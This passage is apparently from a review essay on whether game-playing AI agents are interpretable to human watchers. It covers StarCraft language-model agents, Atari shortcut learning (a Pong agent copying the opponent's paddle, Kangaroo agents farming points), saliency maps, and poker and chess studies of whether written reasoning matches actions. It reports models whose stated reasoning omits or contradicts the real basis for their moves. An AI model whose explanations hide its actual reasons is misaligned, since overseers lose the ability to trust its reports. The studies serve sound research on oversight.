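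If the raters watched those battles, the two agents fought different opponents. Ma and colleagues built AVACraft partly because they thought SMAC's computer opponent was too simple. If they removed its flaw, AVA could not have exploited it, and a score of 5 for not doing so would be no achievement. The MARL agents may also have won most of their battles in the video, in which case the gap in win rates would not explain their low scores.

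AVACraft could support a much more informative comparison. It gives both kinds of agent images, text descriptions and exact unit data, and the MARL networks that Ma and colleagues trained in it include an encoder for a 160-by-120-pixel image of the screen. Raters could watch agents of each kind play, some with image input and some without. If the image makes play look more human, it should raise the scores of both kinds. If only the language-model agents score well, with or without the image, then the image does not explain their higher scores.

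### How much can eight people show?

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, and they give this as one reason for using a Mann-Whitney U test. The test ranks the scores for both agents together and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would separate the agents at least as well. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

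With two people in the novice group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, however much both prefer AVA. Suppose they gave MARL a 2 and a 3, and AVA a 4 and a 5, which separates the agents as clearly as possible. If the kind of agent made no difference, any two of the four scores would be equally likely to be AVA's. Of the six possible pairs, one gives AVA the two highest scores and another gives it the two lowest, so chance would produce a separation this clear two times in six.

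If *n* people score each agent, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways of choosing *n* scores from 2*n*:

*p*ₘᵢₙ = 2 / C(2*n*, *n*).

| People scoring each agent | Ways to divide the scores | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the novice group) | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 (the experts, or the mid-tier players) | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 8 (everyone) | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

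So none of the three groups could have produced a significant result by itself, even with the experts' almost perfect separation of the agents, although all eight people together easily could. Showing that experts see a bigger difference than novices do is even harder. There are only ten ways to split the three experts and two novices into groups of three and two, so even if every expert saw a bigger difference than both novices, the two-sided p-value could be no lower than 0.2.

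The Mann-Whitney test also assumes that different people scored each agent, but here the same people scored both. A sign test would suit this design better, because it counts how many people preferred AVA. If all eight did, the p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, which is larger than 0.0002 but still well below 0.05.

Having each person score ten replays does not solve the problem of the small sample, because the scores are still the opinions of two people. If each person scores five replays per agent, AVA and MARL get ten scores each, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.00001. But a spectator who dislikes units that jitter will mark down all five MARL replays for the same reason, so the fifth score adds little to the first four. The test treats each score as independent evidence, so its p-value will be far too small.

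A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If *k* people give *m* scores each, and the correlation between scores from the same person is ρ, the scores are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight people with five scores each give 40 scores per agent. If ρ were 0.8, which is only an example, those 40 would be worth about 9.5.

Judging by the published averages, the participants may not have scored each replay separately. For both groups of three people, every average ends in .0, .3 or .7, and for the group of two, every average ends in .0 or .5. Averages end this way when each person gives one whole number for each kind of agent. Five separate scores per person would usually produce other endings too, such as .1 or .6.

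Most of the eight players had played a lot of StarCraft, and nobody had told them which agent they were watching. As a group, they found AVA's battles far more sensible and human-like than the MARL battles. The difference is too large and consistent for chance to be a good explanation, and experienced players are well suited to judge how human-like the play is. But the result applies only to these replays, and it does not show that the players understood AVA or that they liked its battles because it used pixels or words.

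### An earlier agent that used only text

Before the AVA paper, its lead author, Ma, had worked on a StarCraft II agent that used language without pixels. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced TextStarCraft II, an environment that turns the state of a full match into lines such as "Minerals: 500". The language model decides what to build, train and research, and ordinary scripts control the individual units.

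In the paper, Grandmaster-level players scored four chatbots' answers to questions about StarCraft, such as how to counter an attack by Roaches and Hydralisks. They did not judge the agent, and the scores measure knowledge of the game rather than skill at playing it. The players did not know which chatbot had written each answer. GPT-4 got the highest average, 4.77, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, got the lowest, 3.79. GPT-4 also acted as a judge and gave its own answers 5.17.

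The researchers themselves argued that the agent was interpretable, using examples from its logs. They compared it with AlphaStar, a DeepMind RL agent that had reached Grandmaster level. In one match, AlphaStar failed to build defences before an air raid. In another, the language-model agent inferred from the enemy's buildings that an early Roach attack was likely and ordered defensive structures. Its log is easy to follow and records the threat before the order. However, the researchers chose both examples, which came from different matches, and no outside observer said whether the log had helped.

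In another of their examples, 46 seconds into a match, the model wrote that its "army supply is 16" and, a few lines later, that it had no units except workers. In the game data, 16 was the total supply in use, and workers accounted for 15 of it. As with AVA's remark about the healthy Marine, only a reader who knows the game would notice the mistake. But here the reader can check it, because the agent's whole input is text and appears in the same log.

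In the TextStarCraft II paper, Ma and colleagues also had people play against Qwen 1.8B, a small model they had trained further on logs from GPT-3.5. It lost all ten games against a professional and all ten against a Grandmaster, won five of ten against a Gold-league player, and won all ten against a beginner. To save computing resources, the researchers had removed the written reasoning from its training data, so it did not write out its analysis in these games.

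Neither study showed experts a move together with the agent's reason for it. In the 2024 study, they graded written answers that no agent had used in play, and in the AVA study they graded play without the text that accompanied it. In the earlier paper, the developers also claim interpretability for an agent that never sees the screen. They base this claim entirely on the logs, so a claim of this kind does not require the agent to see what a human observer sees.

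### Newer models in real-time strategy games

Most of AVA's results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, such as GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3-VL. Its larger version won an average of 23.8% of battles across thirteen maps, about twice the smaller version's rate. It won no battles on several hard maps, which they attribute to "genuine capability ceilings of current VLMs".

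Newer models do better in some settings, though their results depend heavily on the program around them. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models in Beyond All Reason, a strategy game with bigger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The models receive pictures and text, and the game pauses while they reason, so slow reasoning doesn't put them at a disadvantage. Gemini-3.7-Flash did best. Kim and colleagues also had people play through the same interface, with the same observations.

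| Type of match | Gemini-3.7-Flash, win rate at levels 1 / 2 / 3 | People, win rate at levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% / 43% / 30% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Two against two | 83% / 40% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Three against four | 17% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20% / 7% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 70% |

The opponents are the game's built-in computer players at three levels of difficulty. The model can win a simple duel every time at the lowest level, but it rarely wins when it fights alongside allies against a larger team or faces several enemies. Stronger models are already out, so these figures will also soon be out of date.

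Kim and colleagues found that the same Gemini model won 100% of duels at the lowest level with their own program, but only 17% with the method from TextStarCraft II. A low win rate can therefore result from the surrounding program as much as from the model, and this probably applies to AVA's results as well.

Kim and colleagues' program also produces text that could be useful to a watcher. In full matches, the model normally makes decisions once per minute of game time. It groups its units and writes a plan for each group, with conditions for moving from one command to the next. The game then carries out the plan without calling the model again, unless something important happens. The plan directly controls the units, so someone who had read it could predict a group's next move and see whether it happened. But the study measured only how well the agent played, so nobody knows whether people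 would find these plans easy to use.

The researchers tested how the picture affects the agent's play. When they removed it but kept the text the same, the agent's win rate in duels at the middle level fell from 43% to 20%, and the agent kept less of the map in view. It won 13 of 30 games with the picture and 6 of 30 without it, so chance may account for part of the drop. A study of human watchers could likewise show people the agent playing with and without the picture and ask them to predict its next move.

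## Does playing from pixels make an agent's choices easier to follow?

Kim and colleagues' agent won more often with the picture than without it. This does not support the shared-view claim, because a picture can improve an agent's play without making its choices easier for people to follow.

### What a shared screen rules out

Minesweeper shows why playing from pixels might make an agent's choices easier to follow. The player opens squares on a grid, some of which hide mines, and uses the numbers on open squares to work out which other squares are safe. An agent that could read the game's memory would know where every mine was. It might keep opening squares that no visible number showed to be safe and never hit a mine, and a watcher couldn't find the reason by studying the board. If the agent gets only pixels, the watcher at least knows that all the agent's information about the current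 game has appeared on the screen.

But developers can also hide information from an agent without making it play from pixels. In *Game2Player* (2026), a language model writes programs that play games using structured state, such as exact positions, speeds and health values. The rules forbid the programs from using anything the game deliberately conceals, such as mines under unopened squares, face-down cards and the next random number.

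People can also read pixels more easily than game data. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) offers agents both formats and calls the pixel version "more human-readable". The other version describes the player's surroundings with 21 grids of ones and zeros, each 7 by 9, for a total of 1,323 numbers, plus a list of what the player is carrying. Watchers don't have to read these numbers, because a program can draw the normal game screen for them whatever the agent receives. The input format therefore matters to a watcher only if it changes how the agent decides or how well the watcher can work out its reasons.

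No study seems to have measured how well observers understand otherwise identical agents that receive either pixels or structured state. The closest is *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), in which people watched videos of players finding their way through a game and judged which looked more human. In one of its two studies, 78% of participants on average chose a "hybrid" agent over a "symbolic" one. The hybrid agent also did better when *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) used a statistical test to compare both agents' routes with human routes. The names suggest that the hybrid agent received images as well as game data. But the judges rated how human the agents looked, not how well they understood the agents.

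The other evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari games from pixels. These agents work from the same screen a human observer sees, but they give no reasons for their choices.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and one scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play Pong from the last four frames of the screen. The agents beat the game's built-in opponent by 16.4 points on average, slightly better than the human benchmark of 14.6.

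When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, these agents did about as badly as random play and failed even to catch the ball, although the ball was still visible and the opponent was still playing. Anyone watching the agents play with the paddle visible would assume that they followed the ball.

The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore position its paddle correctly by copying the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on screen. Training rewards the agent for scoring points, regardless of which object it tracks.

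This is a serious problem for the shared-view claim. The watcher and the agent had the same evidence, and the opponent's paddle was visible throughout, but the watcher was looking at the ball.

A prediction test during normal play would not have revealed the mistake either. "It follows the ball" and "it follows the other paddle" predict almost the same moves, so an observer with the wrong theory would score nearly perfectly. The two theories predict clearly different moves only when somebody changes the game.

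One objection is that a screen without an opponent looks unlike anything the network saw in training, and networks often fail on unfamiliar images. Delfosse and colleagues partly answer this with another version of Pong, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They report that the results in both versions cast doubt on whether the agents had been playing for the right reasons. They had also built another agent whose rules they could read, which gave them a separate reason to suspect that agents were relying on the opponent's paddle.

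### Concepts that people can edit

This other agent is called a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. An ordinary pixel network goes from the frames *s* to an action *a* through layers of numbers that have no names. A SCoBot goes through two stages that people can inspect:

*s* → Ω → Γ → *a*.

Ω is a list of the objects in the game, with properties such as type, position and size. Γ is a list of relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from the ball to a paddle. Fixed formulas calculate these relations from Ω. These quantities form a "bottleneck" because the agent chooses its action from them alone.

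The researchers train the last stage as a small neural network, then convert it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. In a skiing game, for example, the SCoBot turned right because its horizontal distance from the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This seemed strange, so the researchers looked more closely at the opponent and noticed that it was following the ball. When they hid the opponent to test the idea, the performance of both the SCoBot and the pixel agents collapsed.

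The researchers removed the shortcut by deleting the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects, so that no rule could refer to it. The edited agent learned to win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. It scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the unedited version, and could play when the opponent was invisible. The same edit would be much harder in a pixel network, because no part of the network is labeled "opponent".

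People can spot some faults without a decision tree. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but agents tended to stay at the bottom punching monkeys, which earned more points. A viewer who knows the aim of the game can see that something is wrong. The Pong fault was hard to see because the agent's moves were correct even though the rule behind them was not.

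Delfosse and colleagues gave the SCoBots objects read from the game's memory, rather than pixels, to save computing time. They could understand this agent's fault because it used named concepts. The same fault stayed hidden in the agents that played from the pixels a human watcher sees, so sharing the watcher's view did not help.

An object detector could in principle supply the same concepts from the screen. The researchers simulated an imperfect one by hiding 5% of the objects and adding small errors to their positions. Agents that used a neural network for the last stage learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, a list of objects leaves out things like the maze in Ms. Pacman. The researchers also read the trees themselves and did not test whether other people could follow them.

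### How a saliency map works

Delfosse and colleagues also made saliency maps for their pixel agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agents seemed to be playing Pong sensibly, so the maps would have wrongly reassured an observer.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used way of making these maps. They blur one small spot on the screen and measure how much the network's output changes. If *I* is the current frame and *A* is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

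*I*′ = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. *M* is a mask that is highest at the chosen spot and fades to zero around it, so *I*′ is the original frame blurred around that spot.

The network gives each action a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. If *u*(*I*) is the list of raw scores for a frame, the saliency of the spot at position (*i*, *j*) is

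*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖*u*(*I*) − *u*(*I*′)‖²,

or half the sum of the squared changes. Greydanus and colleagues calculated this at every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80-by-80 frames, that means 256 smudges per frame. They then coloured the spots with high values.

Suppose a Pong agent scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 2, so the ball's saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring an empty corner only lowers "up" to 1.9, so the corner's saliency is 0.005. The ball therefore appears bright on the saliency map, while the corner stays dark.

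But the ball would also get a saliency of 1 if blurring it had changed the scores to 3 and 0, which would make the agent even more likely to go up. Squaring the changes removes their direction, so the map doesn't show whether the ball was a reason for or against going up. It also doesn't show what the agent uses an object for. The opponent's paddle will glow whether the agent is trying to aim past it or using it to find the ball.

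### What people concluded from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to explain several agents, including a Pong agent that won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The map showed that as the ball came towards the agent, blurring almost anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, made little difference. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked because the game was predictable.

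This is quite different from copying the opponent's paddle, but both explanations may be right because the two teams trained their agents differently. Either way, a watcher who thought these agents simply followed the ball would have been wrong about both.

The maps also helped with agents that played badly. In Ms. Pacman, some partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

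Greydanus and colleagues tested whether maps could reveal an agent that played well for the wrong reasons. They trained agents to predict the move a strong player would choose, and added dots that encoded that move to the top of each frame. These "overfitted" agents could read the answer from the dots. A control group received random dots, so it had to use the game itself. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

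They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, first from the plain videos and then from the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
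| The overfitted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After watching the plain videos, more students chose the overfitted agent than the control. Most also thought it mainly used the ball. Seeing the same game as the agent did not help them, but with the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31.

Thirteen students still did not give the right answer, and the test was easier than most real cases because the researchers had planted the shortcut in a part of the screen where nothing else would explain the glow. A glow on the paddle in Pong would be more ambiguous, because a good player might well look there. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

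### Changing the game to test the map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, but only three of the claims had additional experimental evidence. For the rest, researchers had looked at the map and the agent's behaviour and come up with an explanation that fitted both.

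They tested three such stories in versions of Atari games whose state they could change. Changing the state has an advantage over blurring, which creates images the game would never show. A network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it normally plays.

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. The saliency map highlights this tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened if the tunnel moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The agent's response depended on the tunnel's position, so it had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

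The results for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, were more mixed. On the map, the score display often glowed as brightly as the agent's own character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to track how far through the game it was, since the game always unfolds in the same way. The researchers tried freezing the score, resetting it to zero every few moments, replacing it with random numbers and making it count down from 3,000. Each change hurt the agent's results by a different amount, so the map was right that the score mattered, which few people would have suspected. But the score glowed about as brightly throughout, so nobody could have used the map to predict how much harm each change would do.

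Atrey and colleagues came up with the last explanation themselves. From watching the maps, they had the impression that the Amidar agent noticed enemies when they came close. But across 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had almost no relationship to how brightly it glowed on the maps, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding ideas to test but should not count as explanations. The Pong case supports this, because the maps highlighted the right objects and still gave a false impression. Towers and colleagues used Ms. Pacman to test whether ordinary users can at least identify an agent's goal from such maps.

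### When the text reveals a misread screen

One of the 46 claims was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues objected that no observation could show this to be false, since the agent only outputs moves. When a vision-language model writes "there is an enemy on the left", a watcher can at least compare that statement with the screen.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths et al., 2025) collected many such statements. Models from 2024 and early 2025 played popular 1990s games using only the screen, not the game's memory. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark. Today's models are much stronger, but these failures are still useful because the models produced written reasoning as they played.

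In the shooting game Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the first room and then kept firing at a dead enemy until it ran out of ammunition and got stuck. It wrote, "the enemy is still alive. I need to adjust aim again and fire." The reasoning makes sense if the enemy is alive, so it would convince someone who read only the text, but someone who could also see the body on the floor would spot the mistake immediately.

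Without the text, the watcher might have thought that the agent was wasting bullets on purpose or had a fault in its controls.

The next example is harder to diagnose. In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, the player has to talk to a man and get a shield before leaving the first room. GPT-4o stood beside him and wrote that it would keep pressing a button "to complete the dialogue", although no dialogue had appeared. It later tried to leave on the mistaken premise that they had already spoken. A viewer who had just tuned in could not have checked this against the current screen. GPT-4o also wrote many sensible reminders, such as to confirm that it had the shield before going outside.

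Sometimes the text is right but the moves are wrong. In the same room, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should go down to the door, but kept pressing "down" without lining itself up with the doorway. It had earlier written that the door was to its lower left, so it probably hadn't misjudged the door's position, and previous frames showed that it wasn't making progress. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues therefore describe this as a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. An observer can see that the text and the moves don't match, but the text doesn't explain why.

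A written reason reveals a misreading only if it mentions what the model misread. In Doom II, the model could have written "I will adjust my aim slightly to the left" and fired the same shots, but that sentence would not have shown an observer that the model wrongly thought the enemy was alive.

### When the agent reads something else as well

When an agent receives text alongside the picture, it may describe the screen incorrectly for reasons unrelated to how well it sees. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that operate websites and apps, which often receive both a screenshot and the code that describes the page. In one example, the screenshot showed a button that read "Reservations", but the researchers changed the button's text in the code to "Budget Truck" and asked the model what was written on the button.

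The seven models tested read between 85% and 93% of such items correctly from the screenshot alone. When the conflicting code was added, they gave the code's answer for 30% to 75% of the items they had read correctly. GPT-5.4 did so for 51%. Capable models mostly answered from the screenshot when the question was about icons and types of control, so the problem mainly affects text.

The researchers also found naturally occurring conflicts on live websites, where a clock or share price changed after a program copied the code but before it took the screenshot. Some models followed the outdated code up to 88% of the time.

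A person watching such an agent would see it treat a "Reservations" button as if it said "Budget Truck" and conclude that it had misread the label, even though it could read it correctly. A saliency map might not help, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found signs that the model had processed the visual evidence and then overridden it.

The result suggests that an agent such as AVA could read its screenshot correctly and still rely on its unit data. However, the result did not come from games, where the data and the picture normally agree.

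### Separating seeing from deciding

Even with a pixel-only agent, it can be hard to tell whether a bad move came from misreading the screen or from poor judgement. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues tried to separate these causes with three very simple games. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten circles, so they could locate objects on the screen. When they had to drag a circle along a line, Claude completed one level in ten and Gemini completed none. Poor perception therefore probably didn't cause their trouble with dragging, though following a line takes better perception than finding a circle.

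In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, models write programs, which makes a more thorough separation possible. The study's benchmark, PlayScriptBench, has 16 browser games that the programs must play from pixels. Each program has a `perceive` function that reads the frame, a strategy that chooses moves, and between them a layer of helper code that checks useful conditions, such as whether it is safe to jump.

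The researchers have correct versions of `perceive` and the helper code for every game, so they can run a model's strategy with perfect information and then with the model's own code. If the strategy does well only with perfect information, the fault is in how the program reads the game. If it does badly both times, at least part of the fault is in the strategy.

| Model | Accuracy of its `perceive` function | Accuracy of its helper code | Strategy score with correct information | Strategy score with its own code |
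|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 58% | 0.255 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 61% | 33% | 0.600 | 0.052 |

For each game, a score of 0 is the worst result among the 13 models tested and 1 is the best. Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote good strategies, but nearly all of them failed when they relied on its own reading of the screen. GPT-5.6 Luna was better at extracting facts but worse at using them. GLM-4.6V scored only 0.144 even with correct information, so misreading the screen cannot be its only problem.

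The swap replaces `perceive` and the helper code together, so it can't show which one is at fault. The separate accuracy figures help. In the game Knife Hit, one `perceive` function was 74% accurate and the helper code was 3% accurate. The researchers say perception errors grew as they passed through the helper code. But according to their description of the grading, they tested the helper code on correct facts. If so, it must have had serious faults of its own.

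This method doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately, but it finds faults in the program, not in the model's vision. A model might recognise a bird in a screenshot and still write poor code for finding one.

Splitting the agent into parts that people can inspect made at least one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, much worse at playing from the screen. The model scored 0.357 when it looked at the screen every tenth of a second and chose each move directly, while its programs scored 0.052 from pixels alone. The researchers instead compare the 0.357 with the 0.600 that its programs scored when given correct information. The study measured only how well the programs played, so it does not show whether an observer would find them easier to follow.

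### Do the models process a game as players do?

A shared screen would be more useful to observers if the agent also interpreted the picture as people do. *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the brains of 32 people who played Atari-style games in a scanner. The researchers gave the models frames from each person's games and used the models' internal activations to predict activity across the surface of the brain. They tested the predictions on parts of the scan that they had not used to fit them.

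The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.047 when a vision-language model received game frames with instructions to analyse the game or choose a move, and 0.029 when it received only the frames. Features from two agents designed to learn games gave correlations of 0.013 and 0.005. A perfect prediction would give 1, which is unrealistic here because brain scans are noisy and the average includes areas that have little to do with the game.

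The vision-language model did better than the game-learning agents, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers used only how often the deep RL network, which scored 0.005, chose each action, not its internal activations. So the result doesn't show that a vision-language model processes the picture in a more human way than a pixel-trained RL network does. With correlations this small, observers have little reason to assume that the model sees the game as they do.

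Oota and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning trace matched brain activity better than its final answer. Qwen3.5's activations at the last word of the trace had a correlation of 0.012 with brain activity, compared with 0.031 for the answer. Averaging the activations over the whole trace raised the correlation to 0.036, so the comparison depends on how the researchers summarise the trace.

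## Is the reasoning an agent writes the reasoning that produced its move?

An agent can read the screen correctly, write a sensible paragraph about it and then choose its move on other grounds. One way to look for this is to check derivation and execution. Derivation is whether the agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning. It would be faulty if the agent in charge of the wounded archer wrote "The archer is healthy and the bridge is safe, so I will retreat". Execution is whether the agent then does what it stated, which it would fail to do if it wrote "I will retreat" and then attacked.

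An explanation can be unfaithful even when both links hold, because a model can write a flawless argument for a move it has already chosen. But a broken link is much easier to detect than a made-up argument, and it gives observers reason to suspect that the text leaves something out.

### From the stated decision to the action

Poker suits this kind of test because a program can calculate how strong a hand is and compare the result with what the agent wrote. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. Each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. On each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), raise the bet, or check (pass) if there is no bet to match. The models received text, not images, giving their cards, the size of the pot and the number of chips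 they needed to call.

The study appeared in June 2026 and covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. To test execution, Wang prompted the models to write some reasoning, then the decision on a separate line, then the action in a fixed format that the simulator could carry out. Wang compared the decision line with the action. An alternative method used a simple program to guess the decision from the reasoning instead, by searching for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call".

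| Model | Decision and action differ, using the decision line | Decision and action differ, guessing from the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | Too few cases |

The program did badly because reasoning about poker includes moves that the player rejects. It took the last matching phrase, so "I should raise, although a careful player might think it best to call" would count as a decision to call. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's replies. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, which left the program almost nothing to search. That model also left out the decision line in 38% of its replies, and the 1.4% does not cover those.

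Most of the apparent mismatch therefore came from how it was measured. A person skimming a trace during play could make the same mistake as the program, which is a good reason to display the decision separately from the reasoning.

The low rates are still less impressive than they look, because the decision line and the action are a few words apart in the same reply. The model only has to write "raise" twice, and the simulator then carries out the raise perfectly. An agent with a keyboard can make many more mistakes in carrying out its decision. When Llama 4 Maverick missed the doorway in *Zelda*, its stated decision was fine but the execution failed.

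### From the reasoning to the stated decision

To test derivation, Wang ran Haiku for another 150 hands with a prompt that required four labelled lines: its equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, as a share of what the pot will hold afterwards:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. If there is no further betting, a call gains on average

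equity × (pot + amount to call) − amount to call,

which is positive whenever equity is higher than the pot odds. The rule in Wang's prompt was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, to raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise to call.

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and copied out the rule. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is far above 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05), but Haiku called. It wrote that a call was profitable, which is true on its own figures (about 15 chips on average with the 50-chip pot above), but that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

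Anyone who had read the first three lines would have predicted a raise, but the last sentence may well give the real reason for the call. Haiku may have copied out the rule given in the prompt and then decided based on a general impression of its cards. In that case, the remark about marginal strength is faithful to its reasoning, unlike the arithmetic.

Wang compared every decision with a reference action. To choose that action, a program estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and then applied a similar rule. Haiku's action matched the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang then sorted the mismatches in which all four lines were readable, and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

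| Source of the disagreement | Haiku (653 cases) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity was wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| The decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline hand | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku broke its stated rule in 11.3% of all readable decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. The same four lines are therefore a better guide to DeepSeek-Reasoner's play than to Haiku's, and an observer could not know this without testing both models.

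Wang describes this breakdown as a check on internal consistency that does not depend on the reference being right. That is true of the broken rules, since anyone can compare 0.42 with 0.217. But the reference determined which decisions counted as errors and which equity estimates were wrong.

Of Haiku's 218 rule violations, 99.5% were cautious, with Haiku calling, checking or folding where the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that was just bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions, but the rule often allows errors in only one. When nobody has bet, a call costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. A player can break the rule there only by being too cautious. The size of the violations is better evidence for Wang's point. Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the level that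 required a raise, so these were not slips in close cases.

Haiku also followed the rule more often when told to apply it mechanically, without remarks about the quality of the hand. After Wang added this instruction, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

This instruction can hide the agent's reasons from observers. In the hand above, only the remark about marginal strength explained the call. If an agent is no longer allowed to write such remarks but still sometimes overrides the rule, its explanation will be tidier but will omit the reason for the override.

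### Recovering a move from its explanation

Most agents explain their moves in ordinary prose rather than labelled lines, and there is no formula to check. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) tested whether such prose at least contains enough information to identify the move, using 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini received each position as a line of text, chose a move and explained it. A second model, the decoder, then had to name the move from the position and the explanation. This is a prediction test in which a language model replaces the human observer.

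Chess explanations usually name the move, so Parfenova masked parts of them. Strict masking removed moves in chess notation and other direct mentions of the move. For example, it would remove "Ke6" from "Ke6 lets the king escort the pawn" and leave the rest. A harsher version also removed the names of squares, mentions of pawn promotion, and phrases that describe the move.

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its original move from between 38% and 40% of the strictly masked explanations, depending on their style, but named the puzzle's correct solution for only 6% to 9%. In one example, the decoder answered e5e6, the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen, when the solution was d5e4. An explanation that points to the model's own bad move is what an observer needs, because the observer wants to know what this player will do rather than what a master would do.

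However, the explainer and decoder were the same model, and a model given the same position twice may choose the same move both times without using the text. Recovery fell to 7–8% with Llama-3.3-70B as the decoder and to 6–10% with Qwen3-32B. Parfenova then gave these two decoders different kinds of text for 50 of the puzzles.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move | Qwen3-32B recovered the chosen move |
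|---|---|---|
| The position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| The position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The full explanations helped the decoder a lot, but mostly because it could read the move in them. The masked explanations helped so little that the difference could be due to chance.

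The table probably understates what the masked text contains, because the decoders often failed to return any move and Parfenova counted these failures as wrong answers. Llama returned a move for 88% of the full explanations but only 44% of the masked ones. Among the replies that contained a move, the move was right about 17% of the time with the masked explanation and 9% with the position alone, but even 17% is far too low for following a game.

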